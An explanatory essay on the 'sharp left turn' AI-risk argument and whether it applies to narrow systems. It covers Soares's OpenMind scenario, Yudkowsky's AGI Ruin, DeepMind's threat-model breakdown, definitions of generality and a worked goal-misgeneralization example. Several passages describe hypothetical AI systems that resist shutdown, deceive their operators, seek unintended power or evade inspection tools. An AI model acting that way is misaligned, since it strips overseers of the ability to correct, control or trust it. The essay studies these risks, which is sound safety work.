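# Whether the sharp left turn argument applies only to general reasoners

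## The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment

In AI safety research, a "sharp left turn" is a transition in which an AI system's capabilities start to work far outside its training but its alignment fails to carry over. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the phrase in June 2022. The worry is that developers could train a system to be skilled and well behaved, see it pass their tests, and then lose control of it because its skill holds up in new situations and its good behaviour does not. Soares had in mind a system that can work on almost any subject. It is less clear what the argument implies for systems that do only one thing, such as playing Go or predicting the structure of proteins.

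### The terms

A capability is something a system can do, such as translating a French menu into English. An aligned system uses its capabilities to pursue the objective its developers and users intended, within the limits they intended. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, includes a mild case of misalignment in which a user wants to avoid traffic on the way to a car wash and the model advises walking there. In the guide's more worrying case, a model lies to its user because the lie serves some deeper goal.

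A system's training distribution is the range of situations it learned from. If engineers train a spam filter on one company's English e-mail from last year, that e-mail is the training distribution, and a fake invoice in Portuguese lies outside it. A system generalizes when it does well on cases that its training did not contain. A child who has practised two-digit sums and then gets a four-digit sum right has generalized, though not very far.

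The argument compares how far a system's capabilities and its alignment generalize. Capabilities generalize when the system's skills still work in situations outside its training, and alignment generalizes when the system still pursues the intended objective, within the intended limits, in those situations. In people, too, one can generalize without the other. A shop assistant learns to sell under a strict manager's supervision and is scrupulously honest there, then takes a job selling door to door with nobody watching. The assistant's sales skills carry over to the new job, but the honesty may have depended on the manager.

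Capability and alignment are hard to tell apart in some systems. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a chess program. Its makers want it to win, so a version that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned with what they intended. The two can differ only if the makers want something besides winning, such as a program that accepts being switched off in the middle of a winning game.

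### The two texts of June 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this claim in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with competence at least as broad as a human's. He posted the list in June 2022, and MIRI later republished it.

Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot teach a system good conduct by letting it attempt lethal actions and penalising it afterwards. They have to train it where mistakes are survivable and hope that the lesson carries over to situations where they are not (point 10). A rise in the system's intelligence is itself a change of situation, since a more intelligent system has options that a less intelligent one never considered (point 12). He predicts that capability gains will probably come fast, and that many of the conditions alignment depended on will then fail at about the same time (point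 15). He concludes in point 21: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." His grounds are that events correct false beliefs but not misdirected goals, and that general intelligence has a simple core, while alignment has no equivalent (point 22). An undated post, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, applies this asymmetry to neural networks, whose training favours simple solutions. It adds that the system may understand perfectly well what its supervisors want, and that confusion about this is not the main obstacle.

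The phrase "sharp left turn" comes from Soares's post *A central AI alignment problem* (15 June 2022). He expects that some team's AI will one day generalize so far beyond its training that it masters several sciences, well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. It would probably need no explicit training for its most skilled feats. He thinks its alignment will, at the same time, turn out to have been shallow.

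Soares invents a company called OpenMind to show how this could surprise competent people. Its staff train an AI system in many video games and other simulated environments, and find it easy to train the system towards objectives described in English. The system also learns to let characters designated as operators remove it from the game, which stands in for accepting shutdown. In Minecraft, it learns not to strip-mine the landscape, which stands in for keeping its impact low. It learns to answer moral dilemmas as reliably as it answers anything else. The staff conclude that alignment was easy and that they were lucky.

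Then the system's capabilities begin to improve well outside the games. OpenMind had also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this correction survives. The training to accept shutdown does not survive, and the system's goals now include staying switched on and deceiving its operators where that helps. The same staff taught both lessons in the same environments. The lesson that survived makes the system better at almost anything it might attempt, while accepting shutdown was a limit that its operators wanted for their own reasons.

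Soares treats this as the source of two further problems: directing a capable AI towards a chosen objective, and keeping it "corrigible" (willing to accept correction and shutdown, and careful about side effects). He illustrates both with Yudkowsky's example of getting an AI to put two strawberries, identical at the cellular level, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying at that level takes great capability. If the AI makes strawberries rather than something else, its operators have directed it successfully, and if it then stops, it has stayed within limits.

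In a follow-up post, Soares restated the turn as two claims that the OpenMind story does not distinguish. The first is that alignment does not generalize as well as capability does. The second, stronger claim is that the turn is also likely to break alignment properties that the system already had. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Sharp Left Turn*, says that many readers missed the second claim and took the argument for a simple observation that capabilities have so far generalized better. The reviewer understands the argument as describing specific dynamics by which the growth of capability itself undoes alignment.

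The post offers less support than its confident tone suggests. Soares calls his picture of AI progress a guess, and where he expects readers to dispute that the change will be sudden, he says he will summarise his point instead of arguing for it. He considers a language model's good answers to moral questions little evidence either way, because he expects systems to do increasingly well on alignment tests before the turn. He admits that people who doubt him now will therefore probably keep doubting until it is too late. He writes that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that AI systems crossing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might too, though he cannot yet say which thresholds.

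### Evolution as the model case

Both writers rely on one historical case, human evolution. Natural selection shaped the ancestors of humans by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves behind through its own offspring and those of its relatives. In the analogy, selection corresponds to the training process, fitness to the score that training increases, and humans to the resulting system.

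In Soares's account, apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. Both habits produce descendants in their environment, so an observer could take the apes to be well aligned with fitness. Apes could not pursue fitness deliberately, even in principle, because they lack the necessary abstract reasoning. Humans later acquired that reasoning and could have begun to eat and reproduce by calculating what would spread their genes, but they did not. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of good food with such calculations. Their abilities, meanwhile, generalized far enough to take them to the Moon, although their ancestors were never selected for skill at building rockets.

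Yudkowsky's version, in MIRI's edition of the list, focuses more on timing. He places the start of farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and notes that even farming did not immediately separate human behaviour from reproductive fitness. The separation came later, when contraception and much other new technology arrived within a period that was very short by the standards of natural selection. An observer would have seen human abilities grow for tens of thousands of years with no sign of this separation. If AI followed the same course, a long run of good behaviour would be little evidence of how it would behave later.

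This is a single case, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, and one of the first commenters under Soares's post asked how building an AI differs from evolution. The case shows that a process can select hard for one thing and produce a capable mind that wants something else, but not how often that happens.

### The argument in separate claims

Two months after Soares's post, four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to make the argument concrete enough to examine piece by piece. Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divided it into three main claims and two optional ones. (Vika is Victoria Krakovna.)

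Claim 1 is that capabilities will generalize far, meaning "to many domains". A domain here is a family of tasks that share rules, data and measures of success, such as Go, protein structure or network security. The claim requires a system that achieves impressive things and also performs well, without any tuning, in new domains that its training did not target. Humans show that such a mind is possible, but the threat also requires that AI developers are likely to find and build one.

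The optional claims make the scenario more dangerous, but the argument does not depend on them. Claim 1a is that capabilities in different domains will all generalize at the same time, so a system would become good at chemistry and persuasion together. Claim 1b is that the change will be abrupt. Vika and colleagues suggest that this could happen even if each skill improves smoothly, because one missing ability may be limiting all the others. For instance, a system might come to understand that it is an AI in training and how its training and deployment work. Once it can plan with that knowledge, it can use its existing skills much more effectively.

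Claim 2 is that alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the transition, so developers will need a different kind. The earlier techniques suited earlier versions of the technology, whereas the new version either gets its capability from something new or reaches a qualitatively higher level, perhaps only through more of the same training.

Claim 3 is that humans cannot prevent the transition or align the system during it. They may not notice it, because it happens too fast or nobody is paying attention. Or they may notice it but not make enough progress on alignment in time.

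With the argument divided this way, a reader can accept some claims and reject others. For example, a reader might expect capabilities to spread to many domains, but over years, with time to repair each alignment technique as it fails. This reader accepts claim 1 and rejects claims 1b and 3.

Krakovna later moved some way in that direction. In a review of the post, she still endorsed the breakdown but described the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader threat model that her team had since agreed on. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) lists both among the team's posts, with the broader model dated 1 November 2022. In that model, flawed training feedback and a goal that matches the intended one only during training together produce an AI that seeks power its designers never meant it to have. The model keeps claims 1 and 3 but does not require generalization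 to be simultaneous or abrupt. It replaces claim 2 with the weaker claim that alignment techniques fail on more powerful systems in some way, for example because tools for inspecting a model's reasoning miss its deception, even if the techniques are not fundamentally inadequate. A person can therefore expect catastrophe without expecting the suddenness that gave the sharp left turn its name. Both versions still include generalization to many domains.

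### How much breadth the argument assumes

The wording of the original texts supports the same conclusion. Soares expects his hypothetical AI to master "physics, bioengineering, and psychology", which have little in common except that they are useful for changing the world. He locates the turn in domains that let a system reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees do not. In a footnote, he says he means something more like "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous" than an AI that rewrites itself into ever smarter versions. The Alignment Forum's short introductory entry, *Sharp Left Turn*, describes capabilities as generalizing "across many domains".

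Vika and colleagues argue that the abilities must be broad because nobody is going to train an AI directly to disempower humanity. If a system is ever good at that task, it must be using abilities that it learned for other purposes, so those abilities must apply widely. This explains why breadth makes a system dangerous, but not whether breadth also makes alignment fail. Claim 2 as they word it does not mention breadth. It requires only a qualitatively higher level of capability, which a system might reach inside one field.

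Yudkowsky's list has points that support both readings. In point 22 of MIRI's edition, he explains why general intelligence exists "and not just a lot of unrelated special-purpose solutions", and attributes the whole asymmetry to that general core. But the list opens with a specialized system. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go in about a day, and Yudkowsky takes this as a warning that AI will not stop at human level. In point 8 he argues that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. A system meant to drive only red cars would generalize further than its builders wanted, but still within the domain of driving.

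The analogy with evolution, at least as Soares and Yudkowsky present it, does not settle whether the argument applies only to general reasoners either, meaning minds that can become competent in unfamiliar domains by reasoning about them. Natural selection has produced many superb specialists, such as web-building spiders, but their analogy is with humans, the one species that became a general reasoner.

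A system could be far better than any human at network security but useless at chemistry or persuasion. It would still face situations that its training never contained, because new software appears every week and networks differ. Neither Soares nor the DeepMind researchers say whether its alignment would fail in those situations as they expect a general reasoner's to, or how much harm could follow if it did.

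## What makes a system narrow or general

Suppose a company owns an AI system that finds weaknesses in computer networks. An engineer who calls it narrow might mean that it learned only from network data, that it does nothing else well, or that the company uses it only for this task. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. "Narrow" covers at least five properties, and the sharp left turn argument depends on some of them more than others.

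### The five properties

The breadth of a system's training data is the number of domains the data cover. AlphaZero learned chess only from games against itself, whereas the text used to train a large language model covers cooking, contract law and almost everything else people write about.

The breadth of tasks a system does well is the number of domains in which it is already competent. This usually rises with the breadth of its training data, but a program could be trained on text from every field and learn only to check spelling.

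A general reasoner is a system capable of cross-domain generalization, which means it can become competent in domains its training did not prepare it for. Within-domain generalization is the weaker ability to handle new cases inside the training domain, such as a chess position that has never occurred before. A newborn baby does hardly anything well but can learn an enormous range of things. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes a program at the opposite extreme, which stores situations with the right response to each and, given a new situation, looks up the most similar one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, but it would be no better at learning the next game from a few attempts.

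A world model is a system's internal representation of how things work, which it uses to predict the results of an action. The most important difference in breadth is whether the model includes the system itself and the people who operate it. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the risk of extinction from AI, uses the chess engine Stockfish as an example of a machine pursuing a goal. Stockfish always plays to win, and when an opponent blocks one plan, it finds another. But its world model covers only the chess game, so it cannot plan to stop an engineer from unplugging the computer.

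The last property is the range of effects that a system's outputs can have. In a closed domain the outputs stay inside a game, a simulation or a proof checker, while in an open domain they affect the outside world. The range depends partly on what people connect the system to. A crude program that can only switch a city's power supply on and off still has a wide range of effects.

### Four cases

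The chess engine in the table is a copy of AlphaZero trained to play chess. The protein-structure predictor is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The third system is a language model that an insurer has fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) to sort claims. The fourth is a general model that a software firm uses only as a coding agent, which writes, runs and corrects programs with little supervision.

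| Property | Chess engine | Protein-structure predictor | Language model fine-tuned for one job | General model deployed only as a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Chess games | Protein sequences and structures | Text on almost everything, then examples of the job | Text and code on almost everything |
| Tasks done well | One, better than any human | One, better than any human | The job, and probably much else | Many, of which its owner uses one |
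| Learning untrained domains | None | None known | Probably some | Some |
| World model | The board and the moves; neither itself nor its operators | Regularities in how proteins fold; neither itself nor its operators | Broad; probably includes AI systems and the people who run them | Broad; probably includes AI systems and the people who run them |
| Range of effects | Closed: moves in a game | Indirect: predictions that researchers may act on | Whatever the job allows, such as refusing a claim | Open: code that runs on real computers |

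The chess engine is narrow on every row. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) recounts that AlphaZero could decisively beat Stockfish, then the leading engine, after less than 24 hours of training. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a review of contests between humans and game-playing programs, reports the criticism that AlphaZero could not handle variations of a game without further training. The same learning method also produced superhuman players of Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind ran the training afresh for each game, so each resulting system can play only one.

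AlphaFold differs from the chess engine mainly in what people can do with its output. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, counts AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts protein structures more accurately than the most capable scientists. A predicted structure has an effect only when somebody uses it, for instance to design a drug.

The two language models are used narrowly but have general competence. Their training text contains a great deal about AI systems and their operators, so the models probably represent both, though this is an inference rather than a measurement. The insurer's fine-tuning changes what its model usually does and may weaken some earlier skills, but it is not designed to erase what the model learned about chemistry or people, so it does not make the model narrow in the way the chess engine is.

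Developers who want a narrow system can therefore train it narrowly, which limits what it can do by limiting what it learns, or deploy a general system narrowly, which limits only the tasks people give it. A narrowly deployed system keeps its other abilities, just as a physicist who works as a night watchman still knows physics. This distinction is easy to miss. For example, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on AI policy, lists advanced coding assistants as examples of controllable "tool AI", alongside agents it describes as competent but narrow.

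### How published definitions measure generality

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, has the framework closest to the distinction between skill and breadth. It rates a system's performance against people who have the relevant skill. A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert system reaches the 90th percentile, a virtuoso system reaches the 99th, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level, and is classed as either narrow or general. AlphaFold, AlphaZero and Stockfish are "Superhuman Narrow AI" in this scheme. ChatGPT in 2023 was general but only "emerging", the lowest level of AI performance, because it wrote short essays competently but did most other things about as well as an unskilled person.

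Morris and colleagues also require a general system to have "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning new skills. Their general category thus combines two of the five properties, doing tasks well and being able to learn untrained domains. They admit they have not settled which tasks should count or what share a system must master. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) partly separates the two properties. It adds a middle column, "broad", for systems that handle diverse tasks across several domains, and reserves learning new skills for the general column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, they objected that Morris and colleagues had treated generality as all or nothing.

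*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from the human mind instead of a list of tasks. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human intelligence based on a century of test results, and weights each at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5's results were uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

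A single total doesn't show whether a system can learn things its training left out, the ability that matters most for the sharp left turn. Because the weights are equal, a system could in principle score 80% with no on-the-spot reasoning and no long-term memory storage, and it would be poor at such learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a profile that would show which abilities a system has. The system would be tested on ten mental faculties, including learning and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), and compared on each with a representative sample of adults. But the paper also reports large gaps in existing tests of learning and metacognition, so nobody can yet reliably fill in some of the profile's most relevant entries.

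Chollet argues against measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can produce skill at any known task by building in knowledge or supplying endless practice. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a system could handle other tasks. A person has to learn chess using general abilities, since nobody is born knowing it, but an engine can play equally well using methods that work for little else. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met. Under this definition, if two systems reach equal skill, the one that started with less knowledge and practised less is more intelligent.

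Chollet cites OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, as an example of skill that comes from extensive training rather than general ability. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players at a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players below champion level took only days to find reliable ways to win. By the standards of *Levels of AGI*, such a program ranks near the top of the scale for narrow systems, yet it coped badly with new situations even within Dota 2.

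François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" distinguishes three levels of generalization. Local generalization is success on new examples of a familiar kind, as when a classifier labels cat photographs it has not seen. Broad generalization is the ability to handle situations the developers did not foresee, across a family of related tasks. The paper's example is a car that can drive itself anywhere. Extreme generalization is the ability to handle new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Local and broad generalization can both occur within one domain, so even a narrow system may have to handle situations its developers did not foresee.

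Chollet's test of learning, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. It finds the opposite fault in definitions based on performance, which can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

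The definitions also classify the coding agent differently. Morris and colleagues judge a system by its potential, whether or not anyone deploys it, so a general model remains general when its owner uses it only for code. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its instructions and tools, because testing the model alone no longer shows how the deployed product will behave. They concede that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on the software around it. On their test, a model behind software that blocks every request except programming would look narrow. That result is useful to someone choosing a product, but potential is a better guide to what the system might do if the software failed or the system found a way round it.

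### The objection that humans are specialized too

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that AI should not aim for generality and that humans are not general either. They say humans do well at the tasks that evolution made important and fail to notice the rest. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, seems brilliant only compared with other humans, and a program on an ordinary computer can easily beat him. They also argue that, with limited resources, a system specialized for one task will usually outperform one built for many, so protein folding and laundry should be left to different AIs.

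Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already publicly disputed the view of one of the paper's co-authors, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in December 2025. Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would succeed in every computable environment. He argued that human brains are general because they could learn anything computable if they had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people's time and memory are always limited, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

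Chollet had accepted much of this in 2019. He notes that people navigate well in two dimensions, worse in three and hardly at all in four, and that they are good at finding a short route through a set of points but poor at finding the longest one. He concludes that general intelligence is "not a binary property" and that it varies with the scope of tasks and with how efficiently a system learns within that scope. But he also points out that human bodies and minds can do things far removed from the savanna life they evolved for, such as climbing Everest and learning linear algebra.

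The sharp left turn argument can apply to specialists such as humans, because it doesn't require a mind that can do everything. Human intelligence was broad enough to produce rockets and contraception, and a machine with the same blind spots in four-dimensional geometry could be just as disruptive. The argument depends on whether a system's scope includes the sciences and social skills that give power over the world, which are a very small part of all computable problems.

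The objection is stronger against one of the argument's supports, Yudkowsky's claim that general intelligence has a simple core. If human intelligence is a collection of specialized abilities, as Goldfeder and colleagues believe, there may be no such core, and a system might have to gain breadth one ability at a time. Soares also writes as if general intelligence were a definite destination. Soares's follow-up post describes a system that "slides into" the capabilities of AGI as into a well. If generality is a continuous scale, that by itself is no reason to expect a slide.

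A graded scale of generality does not rule out a threshold, even if none is marked on it. A swimmer whose range increases by a hundred metres a month improves steadily, yet there is one month in which she can first reach the island. Similarly, a system's generality could rise smoothly and its consequences change abruptly, once it can work in some domain that had kept it dependent on people. A threshold might also arise because generality itself rises unevenly. Morris and colleagues expect that progress between levels may be uneven, and that learning how to learn new skills could speed up all later progress, though this is a conjecture.

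If generality comes in degrees, labelling a system narrow is not enough to rule out the danger. A security program might work out how unfamiliar hardware behaves but be very bad at persuading an employee to reveal a password. Assessing the danger would require knowing which domains the program can work in without having been trained on them, how much help it needs, and what it could do there.

### The property on which the argument relies

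The sharp left turn argument depends on a system's ability to learn domains it was not trained in, since Soares and the Alignment Forum entry both describe alignment failing in domains that are new to the system. A system can do many tasks well without this ability. One that developers had trained and tested in every science separately, and that could do nothing else, would be very broad. But its capabilities would not extend beyond its training, and the developers could have checked its conduct in each field. A system that had learned only mathematics, and then worked out biology and persuasion for itself, would fit Soares's description much better.

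The system in Soares's OpenMind story needs a world model that includes its operators and itself in order to plan to deceive them or avoid shutdown. A system could have that knowledge without being able to learn new domains. For example, a customer-service program could have a detailed model of its managers and be unable to learn chemistry. How widely a system can act affects how much damage it could do if misaligned, whatever made it misaligned.

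*Levels of AGI* divides the risks in a similar way. Morris and colleagues expect fears of catastrophe, including that a system will deceive its operators to pursue a badly specified goal, to arise mostly at the virtuoso and superhuman levels of general AI. They think the risks of narrow systems, even superhuman ones, probably come more from human misuse and accident. They do not test this claim and call for a fuller analysis, so it shows only that the researchers who put superhuman narrow systems in their own category also expected them to be less dangerous in this respect.

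On this reading, the chess engine and AlphaFold lack the property Soares's argument requires, although they outperform every human at their tasks. The coding agent has it to some degree, even when restricted to programming work.

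## Which steps of the argument need reasoning across domains

Soares and Yudkowsky both had general systems in mind, so their wording does not show which of their reasons depend on generality. One way to find out is to apply each reason to a system confined to one domain. Between them they rely on four premises:

1. Good reasoning has a simple common core, and many different kinds of training lead to it.
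2. Training leaves the objective open. Events correct a system's false beliefs, but not an objective that matches the intended one only on the training cases.
3. A more capable system has reasons to resist limits such as accepting shutdown, and these reasons override its training.
4. The system acquires skills that can change the world, although nobody trained it in them.

All four premises concern situations that training did not cover. In the original texts these are usually new fields, such as bioengineering for a system trained on video games. One can test whether a premise needs reasoning across domains by replacing the new field with a new case in the same field. For a program that routes robots around a warehouse, the new case might be a building with an unfamiliar floor plan.

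### A common core of good reasoning

Soares compares good capabilities to an "attractor well", a hollow into which everything nearby tends to roll. He argues that many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that a simple logical structure underlies these lessons. He compares this structure to arithmetic, where a few laws explain what happens whenever people pool their apples and divide them up again. A system that practised enough different tasks would learn the underlying structure and could apply it to tasks it had never practised.

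Yudkowsky makes a similar claim in point 22 of MIRI's edition of his list. He adds that the core suits any environment with a lot of regular structure, and he uses this to explain the Moon landings. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives another reason to expect training to find this core: general ability improves the score on almost any task, so engineers can make large mistakes and still produce it. If they meant to teach a model to memorise weather records but accidentally gave it the Spanish Wikipedia, it would recite weather records poorly but might still know more and be smarter than before.

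Training in one domain also teaches lessons that apply across many situations in that domain. A chess engine trained on millions of games learns things about king safety and the value of pieces that apply to positions nobody has ever reached, but not to proteins. AlphaZero's engineers wrote a learning method that worked across several games, but what each trained network learned was specific to one game.

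The online comment *Per reductionism, nothing should be fundamentally incomprehensible or fundamentally beyond reckoning* gives a reason why narrow training might go no further than this. The commenter imagines that the small neural networks of 1995 all learned one simple algorithm that solved many kinds of problem. If such an algorithm existed, the commenter argues, people would have discovered it and would be using it in everything from calculators to image recognition. The commenter therefore thinks that the algorithm for general intelligence is useful only to a system that already has a complicated world model and many rules of thumb, so a simple narrow system would gain nothing by learning it. The argument rests on plausibility rather than an experiment, and it leaves open whether a single rich domain, such as network security, could be complicated enough for the algorithm to become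 useful.

A core that covers only one domain can still explain much of why skill holds up where nobody trained it, which is what the argument needs from this premise. Computer networks share protocols and operating systems, so a program that has learned to break into some of them can break into others. Yudkowsky's system for driving red cars can drive blue ones for the same reason. But a domain-specific core gives no reason to expect that a system that becomes excellent at network security will also become good at chemistry.

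### Objectives that training leaves open

In point 21, Yudkowsky explains why he expects training to correct beliefs more reliably than objectives. If a system mistakes a wall for a door, it bumps into the wall, and training adjusts both the mistaken belief and the habit of thought that produced it. Questions about the system's surroundings have more or less one right answer, so correcting errors of this kind moves the system towards it. Objectives have no single right answer, so a system could hold any of a great many consistently, reflect on them, and find no reason to change. If an objective produces a perfect score on every training case, training won't correct it, however bad its results would be elsewhere.

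Soares describes this using his attractor well. The well has a "free parameter", which is the goal the system is trying to achieve. Good reasoning doesn't determine that goal, and he sees no comparably strong pull towards the one its developers prefer.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* illustrates the difference with two flaws that a model might pick up in training. In one, the model learns a false rule that answers to problems with logarithms almost always start with the digit 2. When it later uses the rule while simulating a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, so the model finds the error and ignores the rule next time. In the other, its trainers try to teach it to be nice, but their ratings also reward flattery, and it ends up valuing both seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. If the model notices the desire for dependence,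 it will use its current values to decide whether to keep it, with no failed simulation to show that the desire is a mistake.

People treat their own evolved traits much the same way, according to the same post. Someone whose adrenaline spikes during a math test tries to stay calm, because the spike interferes with something she wants. But people are not particularly motivated to realign their desires with reproductive fitness.

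This reasoning does not involve a second domain. The logarithm error and its correction both occur in technical calculation. The objective can go wrong unnoticed only if at least two objectives fit all the training cases but lead to different behavior in some new case where the system is still competent. A system that does only one thing can meet these conditions.

### A warehouse router

Suppose a company trains a program to direct warehouse robots, which should take each crate to the packing bench named on its order. In all 10,000 training layouts, the named bench happens to be the one nearest the loading door. A program that sent every crate to the bench nearest the door would therefore get the same score on every layout as one that followed the orders. Which of the two objectives the program learns depends on something other than the score, perhaps on which is simpler for a neural network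 to represent.

The company then opens new buildings, where the two objectives pick the same bench in only half the layouts. Suppose the router has learned to go to the bench nearest the door, and still reaches the bench it is aiming for 99% of the time, whether or not that is the bench on the order. It satisfies its operators when it reaches its target and the target happens to be theirs as well:

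0.99 × 0.50 = 0.495

The operators get what they want in about 49.5% of cases. (If the router missed its own target, it might reach the named bench by accident, but this could add at most half a percentage point.) If the router was equally skilled in training, 99% of crates reached the right bench there. That share has since halved, even though the router still reaches its own target just as often.

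A more skilled router would hardly help, as the same calculation shows for three levels of skill:

| How often the router reaches its own target | Crate on the right bench | Crate on the wrong bench, as the router's objective dictates | Router misses its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 99% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

When skill rises from 90% to 99%, the extra successes split equally between right and wrong benches. Even a perfect router would satisfy its operators only half the time, because the two objectives match in only half of cases.

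The example works only if the new buildings differ systematically from the old ones. Suppose instead that the company had drawn its 10,000 layouts at random from all the layouts the router would encounter. If the objectives disagreed in only 0.03% of layouts, there would be a 95% chance of at least one disagreement during training (1 − 0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.95). If they disagreed in 50%, training would almost certainly include a disagreement. So the domain has to include cases unlike the training ones, as warehouse routing does when a company moves into new buildings.

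The router never had the right objective, and the training layouts hid this. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization and have produced it in simple trained agents. The router therefore does not illustrate Soares's stronger claim, that growing capability breaks alignment a system already had.

### Narrow systems with less room for a wrong objective

A wrong objective is easier to detect in some narrow domains. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, points out that AI developers have perfect external judges only in narrow areas. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs step by step) determines whether a proof is correct. Moral philosophy and running a business have no such judge. The review adds that the universe provides a test of whether a claim is true or a plan works, but not of whether the result is good.

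If a chess engine's owner wants only to win, any plan that wins is also a good result for the owner. A narrow system like this has an advantage over a general one because a wrong objective will lose points somewhere, provided the score covers everything the operators care about and the training covers the domain well. Yudkowsky would reply, from point 16 of his list, that training on an exact score does not put a matching objective inside the system, since evolution had an exact criterion and humans do not pursue it. That may be true of a chess engine too, but an engine with a slightly wrong objective would lose games it could have won, and its makers could measure those losses. The warehouse company can't measure the equivalent errors until somebody checks where the crates went.

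Another difficulty is that a narrow system may have no objective separate from its skill. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an argument about this by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. At one extreme, a system searches through plans for the one that best serves whatever goal it is given. At the other, it has learned a direct response to each situation. The direct approach takes less computation, because a single pass through the network replaces the search, and the system need not learn anything irrelevant to its reward. On this view, fully separating goal from skill takes too much computation to be the normal case, and real systems fall somewhere between the extremes.

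The free parameter poorly describes a router at the direct extreme. Such a router may have learned little more than "left at the pillar, then straight on", and in a new building it would probably not reach any bench reliably. Its capability and its alignment would then fail together, as they do in most broken software. The asymmetry appears only if the router has learned something that still leads it to a definite target in an unfamiliar building. Whether it has learned this depends on how the system works internally, and cannot be determined from the number of domains alone.

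A narrow system may also be unable to correct its own mistakes. The model in the logarithm example recovered because it checked its results and changed its method. A router that neither checks its work nor learns after training will keep making the same navigation errors, just as it will keep heading for the wrong bench. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* predicts that smarter systems will correct their own mistakes. A system that can't do this may still have the wrong objective, but the gap between its capability and its alignment should be smaller.

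### The claim that alignment generalizes further

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues for the opposite asymmetry, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. In machine learning, the component that scores a language model's answers during training is often a small addition to the large model that produces them, and developers have never had to put serious effort into it. A judge can also be cautious by treating anything unfamiliar as bad, while an agent that has to get something done cannot avoid uncertainty so easily.

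*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* gives the example of a person who has no idea how to make a super-plague but is still firmly against making one. People could likewise teach an AI preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. The review finds that the two sides are partly answering different questions. If an AI is robustly motivated to be obedient, that motivation can guide it in many new situations, as the optimists say. The pessimists doubt that the motivation will stay robust as the AI keeps discovering new ideas and options.

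Millidge's case is strongest when it concerns an AI's understanding of human values, but the pessimists' scenario does not depend on the AI misunderstanding what its operators want. He admits that he does not fully know how to make an AI act on human values, and he accepts that an AI optimising directly against its judge may find answers the judge wrongly rates highly.

Millidge thinks a language model picks up human values from general training with little extra effort, because people write about them constantly and the model learns from what they write. His argument implies that narrow training makes it harder for a system to learn the intended objective. The warehouse router was trained only on 10,000 floor plans, which don't show why anyone would want a crate on a particular bench, so it has no wider understanding that could help it choose the right objective. A language model told to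 deliver crates would probably guess that the bench named on the order matters, although it could also do far more damage if its own objective were wrong.

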